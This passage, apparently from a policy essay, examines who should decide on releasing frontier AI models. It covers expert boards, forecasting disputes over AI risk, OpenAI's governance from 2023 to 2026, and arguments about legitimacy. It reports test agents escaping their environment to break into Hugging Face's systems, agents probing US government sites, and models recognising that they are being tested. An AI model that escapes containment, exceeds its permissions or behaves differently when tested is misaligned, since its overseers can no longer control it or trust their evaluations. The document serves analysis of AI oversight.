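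Minton and colleagues warn that their results do not prove that expert directors caused banks to take more risk, since some banks may have wanted more risk and chosen directors who understood it. They found no sign, however, that powerful chief executives had picked experts to approve their plans without question. They offer two explanations for their results. One is that directors owe their duty to shareholders, who keep the profits from a risky bet while other people bear part of the losses, so directors who understand finance will favour more such bets. The other is that experts may be comfortable with complicated investments because they know them well.

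A study of German banks gives some support to the second explanation. *Impact of Supervisory Board Members’ Professional Background on Banks’ Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) covers 200 regional cooperative banks between 2004 and 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on their supervisory boards took more risk and performed no better. Pressure from stock-market investors can't easily explain this, because cooperative banks belong to their members, many of them customers. The researchers suspect overconfidence among the entrepreneurs on these boards.

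The American studies are consistent with each other if the effect of expertise depends on the expert's job. A powerful chief risk officer, whose job is to find and limit losses, seems to help. Directors serve shareholders, so those who understand the risks may take more of them on the shareholders' behalf, as the well-informed directors did in the earlier invented example. An AI developer may therefore do more for safety by giving a senior safety officer high rank, direct access to the board and pay that doesn't depend on launches than by putting a machine-learning scientist on the board.

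The bank studies measured losses to banks and their investors, not to the public, so they provide little evidence about how a risk officer would treat a danger that fell mainly on outsiders. Bank risk officers also have decades of data on loans and market prices, while safety officers at AI developers have nothing comparable for the risk that a model deceives its testers.

### How far experts disagree about AI

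In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events over the next year or two. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist gave a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. On average, AI specialists put the chance that it would cause extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024).

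That eightfold difference could easily change a release decision. In the earlier invented example, society should prefer delay if the chance of disaster exceeds about 0.18 per cent. A specialist who put the chance at 0.5 per cent would delay the model, while a forecaster who put it eight times lower, at about 0.06 per cent, would release it. They could vote differently even if they agreed on how much risk was acceptable, so whoever picked the panel could largely determine its decision.

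Participants in a Forecasting Research Institute tournament argued for months, with prizes for persuading one another, but few changed their minds. The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. It reports that the worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within the century at 20 per cent, while the sceptics put it at about 0.1 per cent. 80,000 Hours notes that even the sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome over a thousand years, so some of the dispute is about timing.

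The specialists may not have been typical of their fields. About 42 per cent of them, against 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes these risks especially seriously. Wording also affects estimates. Members of the public put the chance of extinction about a million times lower when the question used odds instead of percentages, and nobody knows how much this affects specialists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists similar problems with expert surveys in general, including the influence of numbers that people have recently seen.

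In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions after their outcomes were known. Specialists answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individually they did not beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. The median of all their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, as expected from the majority-vote calculation.

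Most forecasters underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the progress that occurred on four measures, and specialists gave it 24.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and specialists 8.6 per cent. Specialist knowledge helped, but specialists still underestimated the progress. If an expert panel underestimated the next model, most of its members would probably make the same mistake, so taking their median forecast wouldn't correct it.

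The forecasters who were most accurate about the near future were about as worried about extinction as the others. So a company can't settle the argument about long-term dangers by finding out who has predicted benchmark scores best.

Newer surveys show specialists and superforecasters closer together on some questions. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel how likely it was that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median answer of 62 per cent among specialists, 70 per cent among superforecasters and 35 per cent among the public. The specialists' median for a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 10 per cent if AI advances rapidly before 2030, and 2 per cent if it advances slowly. The medians don't show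 how widely individual answers varied.

Even this panel struggled to keep up with AI progress. Earlier in the spring, the specialists' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

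The widest published spread of risk estimates comes from AI researchers. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. The median was 5 per cent, the mean was 16.2 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. A panel of five drawn from this group might consider the danger negligible or the most urgent problem in the world.

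AI models agree with one another much more than human experts do. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the same question to 241 models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have written, adjusted by their training, and 18 per cent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Their answers are therefore more like repetitions of a shared source than 241 independent judgements. A developer that used several AI models to check a risk assessment would have the same problem, even if the models came from different companies.

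### Learning from few failures

Doctors, drug regulators and bankers can check their judgement against what happened. A monitoring committee counts deaths, the FDA can withdraw a drug that harms patients, and banks record which loans people repay. Specialists in these fields become skilled partly because they find out when they are wrong.

AI safety experts get feedback on their judgments about some questions but not others. They learn within days whether users have got round a model's filters, and within months whether their predictions about its abilities were right. But they have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the chance of one. The tests also change as models improve, and Anthropic's models may recognise when they are being tested, so good results on an old model are poor evidence about a new one.

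A company could track how accurately its panel predicts things that can later be checked. Before each release, members would write down the probability that outsiders would defeat a given safeguard within 30 days, or that the model would pass a harder test of its hacking skills. Somebody outside the company would score the predictions. After twenty releases, the directors would know which members to trust on those questions and whether the panel leaned towards false alarms or missed dangers. The tournament results suggest that this record would tell them little about who is right on extinction. On that question, the directors would do better to ask for each member's estimate separately, before any discussion, and to see the whole range instead of a single agreed figure.

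## Whether a safety veto survives commercial pressure: OpenAI from 2023 to 2026

A panel or board can judge a danger correctly and still fail to stop the people who want to release the model. OpenAI's record is the best evidence on this problem, because OpenAI has tried most of the arrangements. A nonprofit board once had full legal control of the company, an internal group of experts advises its chief executive, and a committee of directors can halt its releases.

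### November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a commercial subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary and had to put their charitable mission ahead of profit. That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most work as well as people) benefits all of humanity. Microsoft and the other investors had no vote on who sat on the board.

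On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving no examples. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chair of the board, and he resigned the same day.

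Microsoft, which had promised OpenAI about $13 billion, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Many employees were also about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's departure put that deal in doubt. He returned after four days and most of the directors who had dismissed him left, as Stokel-Walker recounts, with only D'Angelo keeping his seat.

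The directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but they could not make engineers work for his successor, and without the engineers the board would have had little left to govern. If the directors had held out, much of the same work would probably have continued at Microsoft, whose directors had no duty to OpenAI's mission. Investors had no legal power to dismiss OpenAI's directors, but together with the employees they forced most of the directors out in less than a week.

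### What the review and the trial settled

The new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings. The lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required it to dismiss him. They attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety.

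The events of November 2023 are relevant to a safety veto because a board that does not believe its chief executive will struggle to oversee safety or anything else. They did not test such a veto directly, since the directors were not trying to stop a model.

Both issues came up in court in 2026. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had put $38 million into OpenAI, accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own gain. *Live updates*, a log of the trial by the Oakland television station KTVU, reports that Musk's lawyer, while questioning Altman, said Sutskever had told the board in 2023 of a "pattern of lying". The lawyer also said former directors and executives had accused Altman of lying about matters that included OpenAI's safety processes. Altman disputed the lawyer's account, spoke of "misunderstandings" and said he had not tried to deceive the board. The judge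 told jurors not to treat lawyers' questions and statements as facts.

On 18 May 2026 the advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal. Because the ruling concerned only whether he sued in time, it did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose or whether Altman had misled the directors.

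### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI had a new structure by the time of the trial. In December 2024 it had proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation, with the nonprofit as a minority shareholder running charitable programmes. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

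Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and also lets it remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI's board created in May 2024, belongs to the Foundation, not the company. It can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release even when the company's own thresholds permit it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

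The rule about the mission is unusually strict. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation can count shareholders' profit as a reason for an early release, but OpenAI's directors must ignore it. Executives could still present a commercial reason as part of the mission, for instance by arguing that revenue pays for safety research or that humanity is better off if a careful company stays ahead. Anthropic used a similar argument when it rewrote its safety framework.

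*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, which campaigned over the change, compares the company's old structure with its new one.

| | Before October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit's control | It controlled the management of the business | It appoints the company's directors and has approval rights over safety and security |
| When the mission comes before profit | Always | On safety and security questions |
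| Shareholders' power to remove directors | None over the nonprofit's board, which was in charge | Two-thirds of the votes can remove company directors, up to a third of the board in 12 months |
| The nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above a cap on investors' returns | 26%, then worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if their value rises tenfold within 15 years |

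Investors gained a power over directors that they lacked in 2023, although it is hard to use. If the Foundation's 26 per cent counts in the vote and it opposes the removal, other shareholders would need about 90 per cent of their own votes:

66.7% ÷ 74% ≈ 90%

The Foundation's right to extra shares could also affect its judgement. A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of about 17 per cent a year, and Not For Private Gain warns that this reward for growth could bias the committee towards releasing models. The bias is probably weaker than an employee's shares would create, because the money would go to a charity rather than to the committee's members. Anthropic's trustees, however, have no such incentive.

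### Who decides on a release

Some reports give the Safety and Security Committee "the final say" on releases. The documents support a narrower claim. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, sets out the steps:

1. Staff test the model and report on its capabilities and safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel whose members the company's leaders appoint for one-year terms.
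2. The group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation.
3. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept the residual risk. He can decide without the group, so it can't block a release by withholding its advice.
4. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it.

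Altman or his delegate therefore decides first, and the decision stands unless the directors intervene. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the committee can halt a release without waiting for the rest of the board. The memorandum also promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, to be set out in a contract. Some releases may therefore need the committee's consent beforehand, but OpenAI has not published the contract or the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers.

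The framework dates from April 2025, before the company and the Foundation had separate boards. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, still refers readers to the earlier one for details of how the company governs releases.

The committee's power is better protected from Altman than from the Foundation's board. The Foundation can change the committee's authority if it tells the California Attorney General in advance, and most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

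The Preparedness Framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

### The committee's delays

Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the Safety and Security Committee. At the Musk trial, he testified that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. On many other occasions, he said, its requests for more data before a final review had led to a delay. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the transcript, adds that Kolter reported no pushback from the company.

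This is the best evidence that the committee's power works. It also suggests that the committee can slow a release without a formal vote, because a review waiting for data can't finish. But Kolter testified for OpenAI's side, and neither he nor the company has said publicly which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A week's delay to a minor update would be weak evidence that the committee could hold back the company's main product for months. There is no public case of the committee refusing a model outright.

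### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The committee's power over releases could not have prevented this, because some of the models involved were unreleased. The outcome depended instead on the staff who decided how to run the test and whether to stop it.

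Those staff had some warning. Not For Private Gain reports that they linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that the test did not have to be stopped. After the break-in, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents were responsible.

It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation. The committee's remit covers the development of models as well as their release, so it could have asked about the safety of internal tests. But its legal power was of no use if nobody told it that a test was going wrong. Boeing's directors were in a similar position before the 737 MAX crashes.

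### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI's next decisions were more cautious. Its framework has a "Critical" level for models that could, for example, attack well-defended computer systems without human help. If a model reaches it, the company must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August OpenAI found that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached that level. The company paused internal work on Astra on 7 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. It also paused some training for two weeks, as Fortune (2026) reported, and did not restart its largest training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level.

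Executives spoke for the company throughout. Amelia Glaese, a vice president, said the pause would last "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

The halt rule helped to stop the work, but the executives it restrained also had the main say over when work resumed. OpenAI had not written the safeguards for a Critical model in advance, so it wrote them during the pause. Changes to the Preparedness Framework follow the same steps as a release, so the chief executive approves them. Breaking the rule also might not have led to a fine. Not For Private Gain points out that the rule appears only in the Preparedness Framework, while California can fine OpenAI for breaching the separate framework it wrote to comply with state law.

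In late September, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* attributes the decision only to the company. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

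On 28 September OpenAI also announced that it would delay its GPT-6.1 Astra model because its researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour.

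| Decision | Who made or explained it | The committee's part |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal delays, before May 2026 | The committee | It requested them |
| Other delays, before May 2026 | The committee, indirectly | It asked for more data |
| Pause of work on Astra, August 2026 | Executives, under a rule in the framework | Unknown |
| Pause in training, September 2026 | The company, without naming anyone | Unknown |
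| Delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Researchers raised concerns, and the head of safety systems explained the decision | Unknown |

OpenAI says that pausing set it back against competitors and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The setback was probably limited. Apart from the hold on the largest training run, each pause lasted about two weeks or less, which is shorter than the 90-day delay Sharma advises boards to plan for. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic, the closest rival, had also paused training for several weeks that summer. OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when releasing a model that its own researchers distrusted would have been especially awkward.

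Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, called the September decision good. But she doubted that the public could trust any of the leading companies to weigh the risks properly with "a competitor breathing down their neck", according to WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*.

### Part-time members and overlapping boards

The committee's members are part-time directors. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had its own staff to oversee the company, though it had hired people to give away money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

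OpenAI can reply that the committee can rely on the company's experts, and Kolter testified that about 200 people there worked on safety. But a committee that depends on the company's staff sees the evidence those staff choose to show it, and its members' skill can't make up for a misleading briefing. The teams that supply the evidence can also change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

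The Foundation can afford its own staff. Fifty specialists at $1 million a year each would cost $50 million, or 5 per cent of the $1 billion that it planned in March 2026 to spend over the following year. It may not have to pay for them itself, because the restructuring terms require the company to provide, free of charge, the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

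That board has little independence from the company, however. Nine of its eleven members also sit on the company's board, and the other two, Kolter and Paul Christiano, would need four of those nine to win a vote. Two directors who joined both boards in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring's first year, adds that Taylor runs an OpenAI business partner and that Altman has more than $2 billion in personal stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. These ties don't prove that anyone has put profit first, but they make it harder to trust a rule that requires directors to ignore profit. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

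Christiano's arrival is the clearest improvement. Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for appointing a second director who did not serve on both boards. He also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano said the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Christiano asked people to judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. OpenAI paused training and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra within three weeks of his arrival, but no public evidence links him to either decision.

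### The dismissal of three safety researchers

A committee without its own staff depends on employees who are willing to tell it about problems. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In an open letter to the company's safety oversight groups, they said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

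Associated Press' *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over alleged breach of trust* (2026) reports that, according to Korbak, the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July incident. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

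OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said that its work required a high degree of trust and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Both accounts could be partly true, since a company has good reason to protect details of dangerous models and may also enforce its rules more strictly against people who cause trouble. Outsiders can't tell without seeing what the researchers shared. The committee could ask to see it, and could publish a finding on whether the company had punished anyone for raising a safety concern. Without such a finding, other employees may decide it is safer to say nothing, whatever the real reason for the dismissals.

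After California sued OpenAI in November over its safety record, the company announced agreements with the outside evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they will have access to some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code and monitoring systems. If they also reported directly to the committee, it would get information that does not pass through the company's executives.

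### Why the delays held and the dismissal did not

OpenAI's directors had more legal power in 2023 than the committee has now, but they lost, while the committee has delayed models without resistance. The main difference is probably how much each decision harmed the people whose cooperation it needed. Dismissing Altman threatened employees' share sales, and they could leave for other jobs. A short delay leaves everyone in their jobs, and some employees may want it, as the researchers who raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra presumably did.

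Suppose the committee wanted to hold back OpenAI's best model for six months, Altman disagreed, and a rival was about to release a similar one. The committee would have the authority to do so, and Altman, as one of eleven Foundation directors, could not dismiss its members alone. He could still take his case to staff and investors. If the committee said as little as the old board did in 2023, employees might again side with him. The committee would have a better chance of prevailing if it had its own specialists to answer his, and if an outside evaluator had already published evidence of the danger.

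The committee would also be stronger if OpenAI's rivals faced the same limits. Altman and Brockman have proposed shared safety standards so that more careful developers do not fall behind, InfoCom reports. With such standards, a long delay would cost OpenAI less, and employees who objected would find it harder to continue the same work at a less careful company, as Microsoft's offer would have let staff do in 2023. The proposal does not settle how to enforce the standards or what part governments would play.

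## Who can hold the decider to account, and by what right

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has delayed models, but the public doesn't know which ones or why, and can't demand an explanation or replace the committee's members. A decider is accountable if others can see its decisions, demand reasons for them, and remove or penalise it. Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind or endanger others, and even a skilled and honest decider may lack it. For example, shareholders can dismiss an ordinary board, so the board is accountable to them, but their votes don't obviously give it a right to endanger people who own no shares.

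### To whom each decider answers

The table compares the five arrangements, with Anthropic's trust as the example of mission trustees. It uses Germany's largest companies as the example of elected boards because the leading American developers do not reserve board seats for employees or the public.

| Who decides | Who appoints them | Who can remove them | Whose interests they must serve | Who may sue them for neglecting their duty | What the public sees |
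|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Nobody, since they buy their shares | Nobody | Their own, though fund managers must serve their clients | Other shareholders, if a controlling owner abuses its power | Vote totals at listed companies |
| Ordinary board | Shareholders | Shareholders | The company and its shareholders | Shareholders | Company filings, but rarely the directors' discussions |
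| Expert panel | Usually the company | The company, unless a contract or charter prevents it | Whatever its terms of appointment specify | Usually only the company, under its contract | What the company lets it publish, and what members reveal if they resign |
| Mission trustees (Anthropic) | The trustees, after the company chose the first five | The other trustees, when a term ends | The trust's purpose, which combines profit with humanity's benefit | The other parties to the trust agreement and very large investors | The trustees' names and the trust agreement |
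| Elected board (Germany) | Employees and shareholders, half each | Whoever elected them, normally with three-quarters of the votes | The company as a whole | The company, or larger shareholders with a court's permission | Company filings and the directors' names |

The people a model could harm don't appoint or remove anyone in the table, unless they own shares or work for the company. Someone injured by a model can sue the developer for compensation, but can't sue the directors for giving too little weight to public safety.

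Shareholders are the least accountable of the possible deciders. Nobody can dismiss them, and if a release goes wrong they lose at most what they invested. Panel members often have to answer to the company whose models they are checking. Making it easier to dismiss panel members would increase their accountability to the company, but it would also make them less useful to everyone else.

### Who may sue over a public benefit purpose

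To sue the directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation for getting the balance wrong, shareholders must hold at least 2 per cent of its shares between them on the day they file. If the company is listed, $2 million of shares is enough when that is less than 2 per cent.

The exception for listed companies makes an enormous difference. At Anthropic's listing price of $83, 2 per cent of its shares would have cost about $22 billion, but $2 million bought about 24,000 shares. Two hundred people with $10,000 each could therefore sue together. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its shares did not trade on an exchange, and the OpenAI Foundation's 26 per cent stake was worth about $130 billion. The minimum stake for a lawsuit was therefore worth about:

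$130 billion × 2 ÷ 26 = $10 billion

Shareholders who sue on the company's behalf must also have owned shares when the directors made the decision, and must first ask the board to act or show that asking would be pointless. Directors with no conflict of interest will rarely owe damages for getting the balance wrong, because Delaware law does not treat that as bad faith unless the company's charter says so. Directors must report to shareholders on the public purpose at least every two years, but need not publish the report unless the charter requires it.

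Investors could also sue directors for being too cautious with a model, since profit is one of the interests that directors have to balance. In the first case to reach a ruling, in July 2026, shareholders complained about the price of a financing deal. Letting more investors sue would make directors more accountable to investors, but might not make them more careful with other people's lives.

### Knowing better and having the right to decide

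Robert Dahl, who argued for letting employees elect boards, also objected to rule by experts in general. *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) examines guardianship, the idea, as old as Plato, that the best-qualified people should govern everyone else. Dahl accepted that most citizens know little about most technical subjects. But guardians would also need to understand which goals are right, and have the character to pursue them even when it did not suit them. Specialists have technical knowledge, usually in a narrow field. Dahl argued that no science can settle how to trade one goal against another or how much risk to take, and important decisions involve both.

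Dahl argued that patients keep control while relying on a surgeon's skill, because they can turn down an operation or find another surgeon. His argument gives a reason to trust surgeons and pilots with our lives without extending the same trust to safety experts. He had already applied it to nuclear weapons in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), where he argued that Americans had left nuclear strategy to a small group of specialists without ever really choosing to.

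Dahl's argument is strongest against a trust like Anthropic's, whose members choose their own successors and whose good character the public has to take on faith. It is weaker against a panel that only reports how dangerous a model is, because someone else can still decide what to do. A shareholder vote is less democratic than it looks, because most of the people at risk have no vote. Shareholders would be a small group deciding for everybody else, and they couldn't claim, as guardians do, to know more or care more.

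In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund allows that some people may know better than others what a society should do. But he argues that this doesn't give them the right to give orders, and he calls the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy. In his view, a right to command must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are.

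In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI about eight times higher than skilled forecasters did. A company could fill its panel from either group, and people who trusted the other group could reasonably reject the panel's authority. They could object to a company's choice of trustees for the same reason. Shareholders don't claim to know better, so they avoid the fallacy of inferring authority from expertise. But they need some other reason why strangers should accept the result of their vote, since buying shares gives them rights over the company, not over other people's safety.

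Estlund's argument doesn't fit AI companies exactly, because they don't give the public orders. The people at risk from a model may have even less choice, though, since they could disobey an order but couldn't opt out of an epidemic the model helped cause.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy may properly give power to officials whom voters can't dismiss. His main example is central banks. Politicians are tempted to let the economy run too hot before an election, so many countries let independent officials set interest rates, with a mandate to keep prices stable. A chief executive faces a similar temptation before a launch, which is a good argument for letting someone independent stop a release.

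Tucker would delegate such power only under certain conditions. Elected politicians must set a clear goal, and outsiders must be able to tell whether the officials are meeting it. The public's preferences must be fairly settled, and there must be good reason to think the officials' tools will work. The officials must not make major choices about society's values or who gains and loses. They must also explain their decisions to the legislature, and the law should settle in advance what happens in an emergency.

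Shareholders fail Tucker's test because they profit from the decision, as the owners of commercial banks would if they set interest rates. Anthropic's trustees fail it too. No legislature gave them their task, and nobody can measure whether they are achieving "the long-term benefit of humanity", a complaint Fried and Reiter also make. An expert panel could come closest if a legislature set the level of danger at which it had to act and the panel published its reasons. But its tests of models might not work, since a model may recognise that someone is testing it.

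### Whether good results can confer authority

Some philosophers think competence can give a person authority without an election. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that people normally have authority over others who would do better by following their instructions than by relying on their own judgement. A patient who knows nothing about drug doses, for example, should follow the pharmacist's instructions. On this view, a good panel would have authority on whether a model can help someone make a weapon, because almost everyone else would judge that question less well.

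Raz made an exception for matters where it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. How much danger to accept for oneself and one's children is plausibly one of them. His argument therefore supports letting experts judge the facts, but gives much less support to letting them decide how much residual risk is acceptable.

Estlund describes an emergency in which competence and need seem to be enough to give someone authority. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders an unhurt passenger to help with the injured. The passenger never agreed to take orders, but refusing would be wrong, and Estlund argues that a wrongful refusal does not cancel the attendant's authority.

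The flight attendant's case supports a panel's authority to stop a release more than a company's authority to make one. The attendant protects people from a danger that already exists, whereas a developer that releases a risky model creates the danger. A body that can only stop releases therefore needs less of a mandate than one that can approve them. It still needs some mandate, because delaying a model that would help doctors find treatments also leads to deaths.

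A long record of good decisions might also earn a body some authority. But if disasters are rare, a good record proves little. Suppose each release carries a 0.5 per cent chance of disaster, as in the earlier invented example. The chance that 20 releases in a row go well is:

0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.90

A company that took this gamble every time would therefore probably have a perfect record. It would take about 600 safe releases to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the risk per release was below 0.5 per cent. A company could build a record much faster on smaller harms, such as users getting round its safeguards.

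Supporters of shareholder control can fairly point out that nobody elected the panel or the trustees, but the people who might die in an AI-assisted epidemic didn't choose the shareholders either. Milton Friedman objected that executives who spend company money on social goals impose a tax that no voter approved. Shareholders who endanger strangers for profit impose a worse burden. Friedman could reply that elected legislatures make the laws and shareholders may pursue profit within them. That is a good answer where the law controls dangerous releases, but elsewhere shareholders are relying on a legal gap that voters may never have meant to leave.

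### Giving a government the last word

If no company body has a right to accept catastrophic risk for everyone, the obvious alternative is a government. Roberto Tallarita reached that conclusion in a *Harvard Business Review* article after OpenAI's crisis of 2023. According to Board Agenda's summary that December, he thought even the most creative company structure could only help until governments take over. He doubted that any structure could contain the profit motive for long, and thought that if an AI system became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a board to shut it down.

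In the meantime, Tallarita wanted outsiders to scrutinise boards' decisions. He also wanted directors with more "cognitive distance" from the developers, meaning directors who see the risks differently from them. He thought the board that dismissed Sam Altman might have had too little of this distance because so many of its members were AI experts.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman, argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that AI companies could not reliably govern themselves under pressure to make a profit. They wanted governments to start writing rules, but warned against rules that leading companies could use to shut out competitors.

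Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants a law that would limit his own power to release models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, and controls on the overall pace of development. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the government could block models that independent tests found unsafe.

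Anthropic's CEO had made a similar call in June, when he asked for mandatory testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes letting the government "block or deter" the release of models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm, but without "overly broad or heavy-handed" powers. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also favours making such choices "through democratic processes", and notes that the federal government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can match.

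A law could also make a company more cautious than it would choose to be. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the state of the art to help develop later models, except in safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei wants Congress to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days. A long delay is easier for a company to accept if its rivals have to wait too.

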